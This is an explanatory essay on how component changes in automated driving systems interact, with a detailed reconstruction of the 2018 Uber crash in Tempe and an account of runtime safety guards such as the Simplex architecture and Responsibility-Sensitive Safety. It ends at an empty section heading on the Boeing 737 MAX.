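Suppose a car's distance estimator reports every distance 20% too short, so that an obstacle 50 metres away appears to be 40 metres away. The planning team doesn't know this. In tests at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), the team finds that the car stops comfortably if it reacts when the reported distance reaches 40 metres. The car needs half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres a second every second, so its stopping distance is

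15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres.

The obstacle is really 50 metres away when the car reacts, which leaves five metres to spare.

Then the perception team removes the error, and the estimator goes from 20% wrong to perfect on its own test. But the planner still starts braking at a reading of 40 metres, which is now the true distance, and the car needs 45 metres to stop. Unless it brakes harder than planned, it hits the obstacle at about 5.5 metres a second, or 20 km/h. The planning team can fix this by raising the braking threshold from 40 to 50 metres, if they know the estimator has changed.

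### Improvements that fail even after retraining

Retuning the later part doesn't always help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied what they call *self-defeating improvements*, in which a better model makes a later model worse even after engineers retrain the later one to suit it. They split the later model's avoidable error into three terms:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

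- Upstream error is the loss that even the best possible later model would suffer because of what it receives. It can grow when the test for the earlier model rewards the wrong thing. For example, a model that becomes better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which ruins it for a later model that has to tell breeds apart.
- Approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to make use of what it receives. If it can separate two classes only with a straight line, an earlier model whose more accurate output requires a curve will make it worse.
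- Estimation error arises when the later model could learn to use its input but has too few training examples to do so.

A model that draws on two earlier ones can also get worse when one of them improves. The earlier models' errors may cancel out, or each may supply information that the other lacks. If an update makes one more accurate but also more like the other, the later model can lose information, and the updated model can become less useful as a backup.

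Wu and colleagues then measured the effect in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model compared images from two cameras to work out how far away things were, and two others used the result to detect cars and pedestrians. The first model estimated *disparity*, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the left and right images. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels and one 80 metres away shifts by 5. Underestimating the shift by half a pixel puts the near object about 13 centimetres too far away and the distant one almost 9 metres too far.

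The original model was trained to minimise errors in metres, which gave more weight to distant objects. Its replacement was trained to minimise errors in pixels, the measure Wu and colleagues also used to score it, and the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They retrained the detectors on the new output and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. For cars, it fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one type of detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another, probably because the new depth model was better close up but worse far away, where most of the cars were.

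These drops are small, but they appeared with both types of detector. Perfect depth raised the two scores to 68.06 and 55.46, so better depth information was useful. The pixel score was a poor measure of what the car detectors needed.

The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate, yet one detector's pedestrian score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The other detector's score hardly changed, from 43.02 to 43.10, but it lost about two points on a second measure that compared positions from above. Wu and colleagues suspect a different cause for the pedestrian results, which is that distant pedestrians in the training data, whose shapes had become noisier, made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

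With training limited to nearby pedestrians, the new depth model did beat the old one, scoring 34.20 against 30.53 with the first detector and 46.14 against 44.10 with the second. The first detector's 34.20 was still slightly below the 34.42 it had scored before any improvements.

### Which mistakes matter to the driver

Average precision has a similar weakness as a measure of driving safety. It counts missing a parked car far down the street the same as missing one braking hard just ahead, and missing a pedestrian on a distant pavement the same as missing one on the crosswalk in front of the car.

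Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by its effect on the planned path. They trained a planner on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, as a map of probabilities for each moment. They run it once with the true objects in a scene and once with the detected ones, and compare the two sets of maps:

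PKL = sum over future moments of KL(positions planned from true objects ‖ positions planned from detected objects)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of zero. Missing a fast car nearby raises the PKL far more than missing a slow one at a distance, although nobody programmed that rule. One leading detector received its highest penalty for falsely detecting an object directly in front of the car. When the same detector falsely detected several pedestrians while the car waited at a light, the PKL barely rose.

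To check the measure against human judgement, Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and a standard detection score ranked the danger of two sets of errors in opposite orders. People's answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, although the comments suggest that some participants hadn't understood the task.

PKL measures how much a plan changes, not how dangerous it becomes. The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores of this kind are comparable only when they come from the same planner, and that engineers must verify the planner first. If cyclists have no effect on a planner's output, a detector that misses every cyclist will still get a perfect score for detecting cyclists.

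### What errors cost the planner, 2025 and 2026

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid this dependence by leaving the planner out. They calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. For a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead of a car moving at 8 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the braking is

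8² ÷ (2 × (25 − 8 × 0.3)) ≈ 1.4 metres per second, every second.

That is gentle, but the lost speed adds up if the phantom persists. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 26 km/h in total, without any hard braking.

Across three detection systems and two datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds for danger. Ranking the systems by error count could also put them in the wrong order. On cars in the nuScenes dataset, a system called CenterPoint produced 40,172 phantoms and one called AB3DMOT produced 36,239, but CenterPoint's would have caused a third less needless braking because most of them vanished sooner. On the other dataset, AB3DMOT did better.

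A third system, BEVFusion, cut the phantoms on nuScenes to 3,440 but missed more cars than either of the others. The MIT and Cornell teams faced the same trade-off in 2007, though part of the difference between the three systems here may come from using one confidence threshold for all of them.

The calculation does not take lanes into account, and about 90% of the missed cars it marked as critical on nuScenes were not in the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using it to choose which errors to examine, but say it cannot certify that a system is safe.

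The effects of prediction errors are just as hard to judge from accuracy alone. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, connected different predictors to the same planner and tested it in simulation. With predictions eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 out of 1 with a predictor called HAICU and 0.55 with one called Trajectron++, even though HAICU's best guesses about other vehicles' positions had a larger average error, 5.70 metres against Trajectron++'s 4.71. A rule that assumed every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction had the smallest error, 3.87 metres, but scored lower than HAICU, at 0.72.

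The planner in these tests avoided the whole area where another vehicle might be, so its performance depended on how each predictor spread its uncertainty. When Shah and colleagues enlarged HAICU's uncertainty fivefold without moving its predicted positions, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.64 in a separate set of runs. They attribute HAICU's advantage to its design, which lets the perception system pass on uncertainty about whether an object is, for example, a cyclist or a pedestrian. But the simulation included no such uncertainty, so the result can't show that passing it on helps.

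A planner used to imperfect predictions can make worse decisions when given perfect ones. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* describes a simulated car crossing a junction while a pedestrian was on the road. The planner avoided the pedestrian when it used its own noisy predictions, but chose a path that led to a collision when the researchers gave it everyone's true future movements. The planner may have adapted to its predictor's mistakes, like the planner with the 40-metre rule, although a single scene can't establish that.

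### Testing the whole system again

After changing a component, engineers therefore need to rerun everything that uses its output, preferably on the same scenes as before to see which decisions changed. Nushi and colleagues did this after every correction. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old component in service until engineers have fully checked the new one, though the copy goes out of date and takes work to maintain. These checks matter more for a robotaxi company because one software update can change a whole fleet, as in Waymo's 2025 recall over cars that passed stopped school buses.

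Training all the parts together removes some mismatches, but Wu and colleagues point out that two later tasks may need different things from the same earlier model.

Testing each change separately isn't enough either. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised its own method for detecting faked medical images. In one round it adopted seven changes at once, each of which was safe alone. Together they reversed the detector's balance of errors, so it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. The detector had not recovered ten rounds later.

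A test of the whole system can still miss a problem if the scenes are too easy. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that recorded driving is mostly uneventful travel straight ahead, in which a car can do well using little more than its own position and speed. A model can therefore score highly in simulation while largely ignoring other vehicles, and a new detector that misses crossing traffic might pass the same test. The test needs some scenes in which the changed part affects the outcome, such as one where a car stops at a junction, backs up and then creeps forward at 1.5 metres a second.

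## 2018: the Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed in a crash with an automated test vehicle. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

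The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). That report and a supporting document, *Vehicle Automation Report*, trace the car's last decisions in steps as short as a tenth of a second. Uber supplied the data on what its software did. Volvo's recorders confirmed how the car moved, but not how the software had labelled the objects it detected.

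The component that labels objects never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Nothing in the car detected this failure, because each wrong label was a valid input for the next component.

### From detection to impact

The SUV was traveling north in the right-hand of two lanes at about 44 mph, just under the 45 mph limit. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. Herzberg was walking from the central median, on the SUV's left, towards the SUV's lane, at a place with street lights but no crosswalk. In the table, "next lane" means the lane to the left of the SUV's.

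| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
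| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

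### How a label became a path

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally expected to follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg's label changed so often that the software kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road.

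The software assigned no goal to objects it labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane and labelled "other", so the planner chose a route to her right, the direction she was walking. MIT's Talos had made a similar plan around Cornell's slow-moving car in 2007.

Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it tracked them under the same label for long enough. The car did detect Herzberg, but its design did not allow for a person crossing there. This differs from the headline of *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019), which states that the car was not programmed to spot jaywalkers.

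Uber's software left out the possibility of people crossing away from crosswalks, though the company had good reason to include it. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way. Uber also used motorised dummies to train operators for this hazard.

### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. When it detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, a step called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

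Uber told the NTSB that it was worried false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. That concern was reasonable, since unnecessary hard stops would presumably cause more rear-end collisions. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

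After the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it calculated that the collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

### The operator

Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to notice an emergency and take over. An inward-facing camera showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

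Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. Records showed her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was watching her personal phone. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports that Vasquez said Uber had told her to monitor the messages continuously, while Uber said she was supposed to monitor them only when she wasn't driving.

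Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people are poor at watching for rare failures. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at it as the automation fails less often. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

Uber's cameras recorded its operators, so the company could have checked on Vasquez. Supervisors rarely watched the videos, although between April 2017 and February 2018 they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez.

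Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to one person, and used the freed staff to run more cars. The operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she was looking at something else.

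### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision-avoidance system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver, and brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's software took control.

Fortune (2019) reported that automatic braking was disabled to reduce erratic behaviour, which resembles Uber's explanation for the one-second delay. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB other reasons for disabling the Volvo system: their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to decide which command to follow if both systems issued one. Vasquez believed that an automatic braking system was still on, according to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*.

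Uber could give practical reasons for switching off Volvo's system, limiting its own emergency braking and removing the second operator. But each decision made safety depend more on the remaining operator, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan that might have led someone to consider the decisions together.

### Changing one link at a time

A log of the crash cannot establish which component caused it. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses Tempe as an example of this problem. The log shows that the car detected Herzberg and followed its planned path. But the wrong prediction could have come from the predictor or from the labels it received, and the planner may also have been unable to handle someone crossing there.

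They test repairs much as Nushi and colleagues did with image captions, but a simulator supplies the corrected output instead of paid workers. If correcting one component's output prevents the crash, that component is a cause. Their tool identified the responsible component in every case in a benchmark of real software bugs. They did not run it on Uber's software, so most of what follows about the individual links is inferred from the NTSB's record.

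Adding a crossing goal for pedestrians might have done nothing by itself, since the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian and so would never have given her the goal. The NTSB is unclear on how the two problems are related. In one passage it attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, but in another it treats labelling and goals as separate problems.

**Keeping the tracking history** would have given the predictor several seconds of sideways movement to work with. But the label "bicycle" held from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, which gave the software about a second of history, and it still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane. The software may have given more weight to the goal it attached to the label than to her movement. A longer history might have changed the prediction, but the log gives some reason to doubt it.

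If the software had labelled her a pedestrian from the start and kept that label, it could have predicted her crossing from her speed and direction, even without assigning her a crossing goal. This seems the most promising single change to the perception software, although the NTSB says only that the software "might" make such a prediction.

**Treating "other" objects as able to move** could have stopped the planner from choosing a path to her right at 1.5 seconds before impact, but that would have gained only 0.3 seconds. It could have helped much more from 5.2 seconds onwards if the software had also kept a record of her earlier positions, which would have given it a direction for predicting her path.

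**Braking without the one-second delay.** The effect can be estimated from the recorded speeds. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 19.3 metres a second (43 mph), about 22 metres from the point of impact. With braking at Uber's limit, it would have needed

19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop. If the brakes had reached that limit instantly, the car would have got to the same point at about 18 mph instead of 39, and 0.4 seconds later, when Herzberg would have been more than half a metre farther on.

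But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their limit, which was more time than the car had. Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph. It would have helped far more if Uber had also changed the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

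Vasquez looked up on her own about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An alert 1.2 seconds before the impact might have gained her about 0.2 seconds, too little for a person to do much with.

There is stronger evidence that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. Investigators who visited the road at night found visibility considerably better than in the police video from the car, which seems to show Herzberg emerging from darkness two seconds before the impact. In a police test, an officer driving the same car slowly could see a person in similar clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid the crash.

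That estimate looks cautious. At the NTSB's deadline for braking, the car was still about 36 metres away, and full braking on that road would have stopped it in about 22 metres. Even with a delay before the brakes reached full force and less than maximum pressure on the pedal, an attentive operator would still have had a good chance of avoiding the crash.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own safety system left on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Without any response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the 20 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later recreated the crash on a closed course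 with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* says the NTSB found that Volvo's system would likely have prevented the crash. The NTSB wrote only that the system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" it. The tests also couldn't reproduce the interference between Volvo's and Uber's radars, so they show what Volvo's system could do without that interference.

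The two changes with the best evidence behind them, an attentive operator and a working Volvo system, would have provided protection that did not depend on how Uber's software classified the pedestrian. Any single software repair might not have prevented the crash, because the other faults would have remained.

### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

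This ranking can make the software's role look small. Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them, so her inattention was an obvious cause. But Uber also had good reason to expect inattention, because it had already caught other operators using their phones. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, refused to call the crash an accident and described it as "a crash that was predictable and avoidable".

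Arizona had allowed companies to test without applying for permission or explaining how they would manage the risks. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had published one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require and evaluate the assessments, and that Arizona have experts review each application before testing began.

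### Uber's changes and its simulation

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed several links in the chain:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and could give pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere.
- Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact.
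- Braking could build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's system stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and the two companies set rules for which braking command took priority.

With the faster build-up allowed under the new limit, the brakes would have reached full permitted force in 0.35 seconds. The car would have reached the point of impact at about 23 mph, even if the software had recognised the danger no sooner than it did.

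Uber also returned to two people per car. It installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and created a safety department separate from the development and testing teams.

At the NTSB's request, Uber reran the crash data through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

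This result shows that the sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash. It doesn't show which change was responsible, since the new software included all of them and other improvements. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied for months, and one success is weak evidence of how the software would handle other people crossing in other places.

Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph, but its cars had been travelling at up to 45 mph when it considered the delay necessary.

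### What happened to Uber and the operator

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another Arizona county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that did not explain why. Polk also doubted that the collision video accurately showed the event, and asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

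Uber settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, report that the company preferred the word "resolved" because it did not admit liability.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea left open whether the conviction would remain a felony or become a misdemeanour once she completed probation. NHPR reported that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take necessary steps and that, with no second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

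The criminal case held only Vasquez responsible. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* questions whether she had enough support to bear moral responsibility for the crash, even if she was legally liable. She seriously breached a rule she knew. Yet punishing her did not change the decisions that had left one person to catch every mistake, and Uber had to reverse those itself.

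## From 2018: guards and safety cases around the AI

If Uber had left Volvo's emergency brake on, it could have acted as a guard in Tempe, overriding the AI when the AI was about to do something unsafe. Seven months after Tempe, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed because an automatic protection took over while the aircraft was flying normally. By then, engineers had been designing such mechanisms for decades and had learned a good deal about when they work.

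### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha explained in a 2001 article. In his model, a program becomes more reliable as engineers put more effort into it and less reliable as it grows more complex. Suppose one team can write a program that works 90% of the time. If three teams split that effort, each of their programs works 73% of the time, and a majority vote among them works 82% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

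In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides on the article, Foo says a single program does better than the vote "nearly all the time". The formula on the slides doesn't quite support this, because the vote does better once the single program works more than about 96% of the time. But that advantage depends on the programs making independent errors, and Knight and Leveson had shown with 27 programs that this is unsafe to assume.

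Sha's alternative was to put the effort into one simple component that can handle the critical functions alone. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives Sha's example of sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items, so that it can only rearrange the list, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. Companies put similar limits on software agents that can spend money or delete files.

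A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's decision rule therefore concerns only whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. The architecture has three parts:

- a *complex controller*, such as a neural network, which does the job well but which nobody can fully verify
- a *safe controller*, which does the job less well but is simple enough to verify
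- a *decision module*, which checks the complex controller's commands and gives control to the safe one when necessary

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the two sets of states that the decision module uses. A state is *admissible* if it currently satisfies every safety limit. It is *recoverable* if the safe controller could take over and keep the system within those limits from then on. If a car is heading toward a wall at 100 miles an hour and is two feet away, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because the safe controller couldn't prevent the crash.

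Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at 4 metres a second towards a wall 4.5 metres away, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres a second every second. At speed v it needs v² ÷ (2 × 2) metres to stop. Ten times a second, the decision module calculates what would happen if the robot followed the AI's command for a tenth of a second and then braked. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this check.

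| AI's command | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 1 m/s every second | 4.1 m/s | 4.1 m | 4.2 m | Refuse |
| Keep the same speed | 4.0 m/s | 4.1 m | 4.0 m | Accept |

If the robot keeps its speed, it fails the next check, because another tenth of a second at 4 metres a second would leave 3.7 metres and the robot needs 4 to stop. The safe controller then brakes, whatever caused the AI to drive towards the wall, and stops the robot 10 centimetres from it.

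An aircraft has many more variables than speed and distance. In Sha's method, each limit, such as a maximum engine speed, forms one flat side of a many-dimensional shape that contains the admissible states. Engineers find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside this shape and from which the safe controller always brings the system back to its target. The decision module switches to the safe controller when the system reaches the edge of the ellipsoid. Some recoverable states lie outside the ellipsoid, so the guard sometimes takes over when it doesn't need to.

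Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The guarantee holds only if the simple parts work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original design protects against faults in the complex controller but not in the safe controller or the decision module. Sha adds that the simple software must run on time and that the complex software must not be able to corrupt it. In the warehouse, the decision module also needs the wall's location.

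### Runtime assurance in aircraft and robots

*Runtime assurance* is the practice of checking and correcting a controller's commands while the system operates. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

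Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that such a guard works the same way whether the main controller is a person or a neural network. Engineers who replace the AI therefore don't have to prove again that the guard is safe, though they still have to retest the rest of the chain. Hobbs and colleagues hold that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard.

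The guard also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A car's guard can usually stop the car, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its guard may fly it in circles. A spacecraft's guard may move it into a safe orbit. Even a car's stable stopped state, which engineers call the *minimal risk condition*, isn't always safe, as a 2023 accident involving a Cruise robotaxi showed.

Other moving vehicles make it harder to tell which states are recoverable. The system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates every position that a car and a nearby vehicle could reach over a short period. If the two regions overlap, or if the car could reach an obstacle, the safe controller takes over. A longer period gives earlier warning but also enlarges the regions, so they overlap more often when nobody is in danger.

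Designers must also decide when to return control to the AI. If the AI gets it back as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch rapidly back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) suggests a minimum waiting time, so that the safe controller can stabilise the vehicle first. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) notes that switching rules which need little computing time become overcautious when the mathematical certificates behind them are restrictive.

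### A safe following distance

Whether a car can recover on the road depends partly on other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules for this on behalf of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They named the rules *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Avoiding every crash is impossible, because a car surrounded on a motorway has no escape if another car drives into it. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "be careful of areas with limited visibility". Any planner can work under these rules, whether engineers wrote it by hand or trained it.

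For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

The symbols, slightly simplified from the original, are:

- d, the gap between the rear car's front end and the front car's rear end (zero if the formula gives a negative number)
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time before it brakes
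- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- b_max, the hardest braking to expect from the front car

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are moving at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, might accelerate by 2 metres a second every second in the meantime, and then brakes at 4. The front car might brake at 8. The minimum gap is

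20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21² ÷ (2 × 4) − 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 or more until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max.

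The minimum gap depends heavily on b_max. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the gap would grow to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and want regulators to set reasonable values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that even with reasonable values, the required braking can be harsh on passengers and waste fuel.

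### When the guard and the AI share an error

The proof applies to the true gap, but a guard relies on a measured one. Suppose the AI and the guard both use a distance estimator that reads 20% too high. Until the front car brakes, the guard records a safe gap of 40.4 metres when the real gap is 33.6 metres. If the front car then brakes as hard as the formula allows, and the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at the minimum rate, the rear car hits the stopped front car at about 26 km/h.

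Wrong labels and predictions could mislead a guard even more. At Tempe, a guard that relied on the main software's predicted paths would have received predictions for a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane. Those predictions would not have triggered braking for most of the 5.6 seconds before the impact.

One remedy is to give the guard its own sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object, partly because this would make testing practical. They estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours through road testing alone would take 30 billion miles of driving. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough with their approach to combining sensors.

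Like the redundancy calculation, that saving depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. If two subsystems that each fail dangerously in one hour out of 30,000 share just 1% of their failures, they fail together about 300 times as often as independent ones would. Thick fog degrades both cameras and lidar, even though they work on different physical principles. Even a camera and a radar can share a weakness if engineers trained both detectors on recordings that contained nobody pushing a bicycle.

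The designer also has to decide what the car does when the subsystems disagree. Suppose each subsystem misses 1 in 1,000 real obstacles and reports an obstacle that isn't there once every 1,000 kilometres, and their errors are independent.

| The car brakes when | Missed obstacles | Braking for phantoms |
|---|---|---|
| Either subsystem reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once every 500 km |
| Both report an obstacle | About 1 in 500 | Very rarely |

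With the first rule, a fleet that covers 900,000 kilometres a day would brake 1,800 times a day for obstacles that aren't there, and some of those stops would probably cause rear-end collisions. With the second rule, the car misses twice as many obstacles as it would with one subsystem. Uber also tried to limit false alarms, by delaying emergency braking for one second. A less drastic compromise is to slow gently when one subsystem reports an obstacle and brake hard when both do.

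A guard may also need less information than the AI. To brake in time, it must detect something solid in the car's path, but it doesn't have to identify the object, for example as a bicycle. The drawback, again, is that the car brakes more often for things like drifting plastic bags.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

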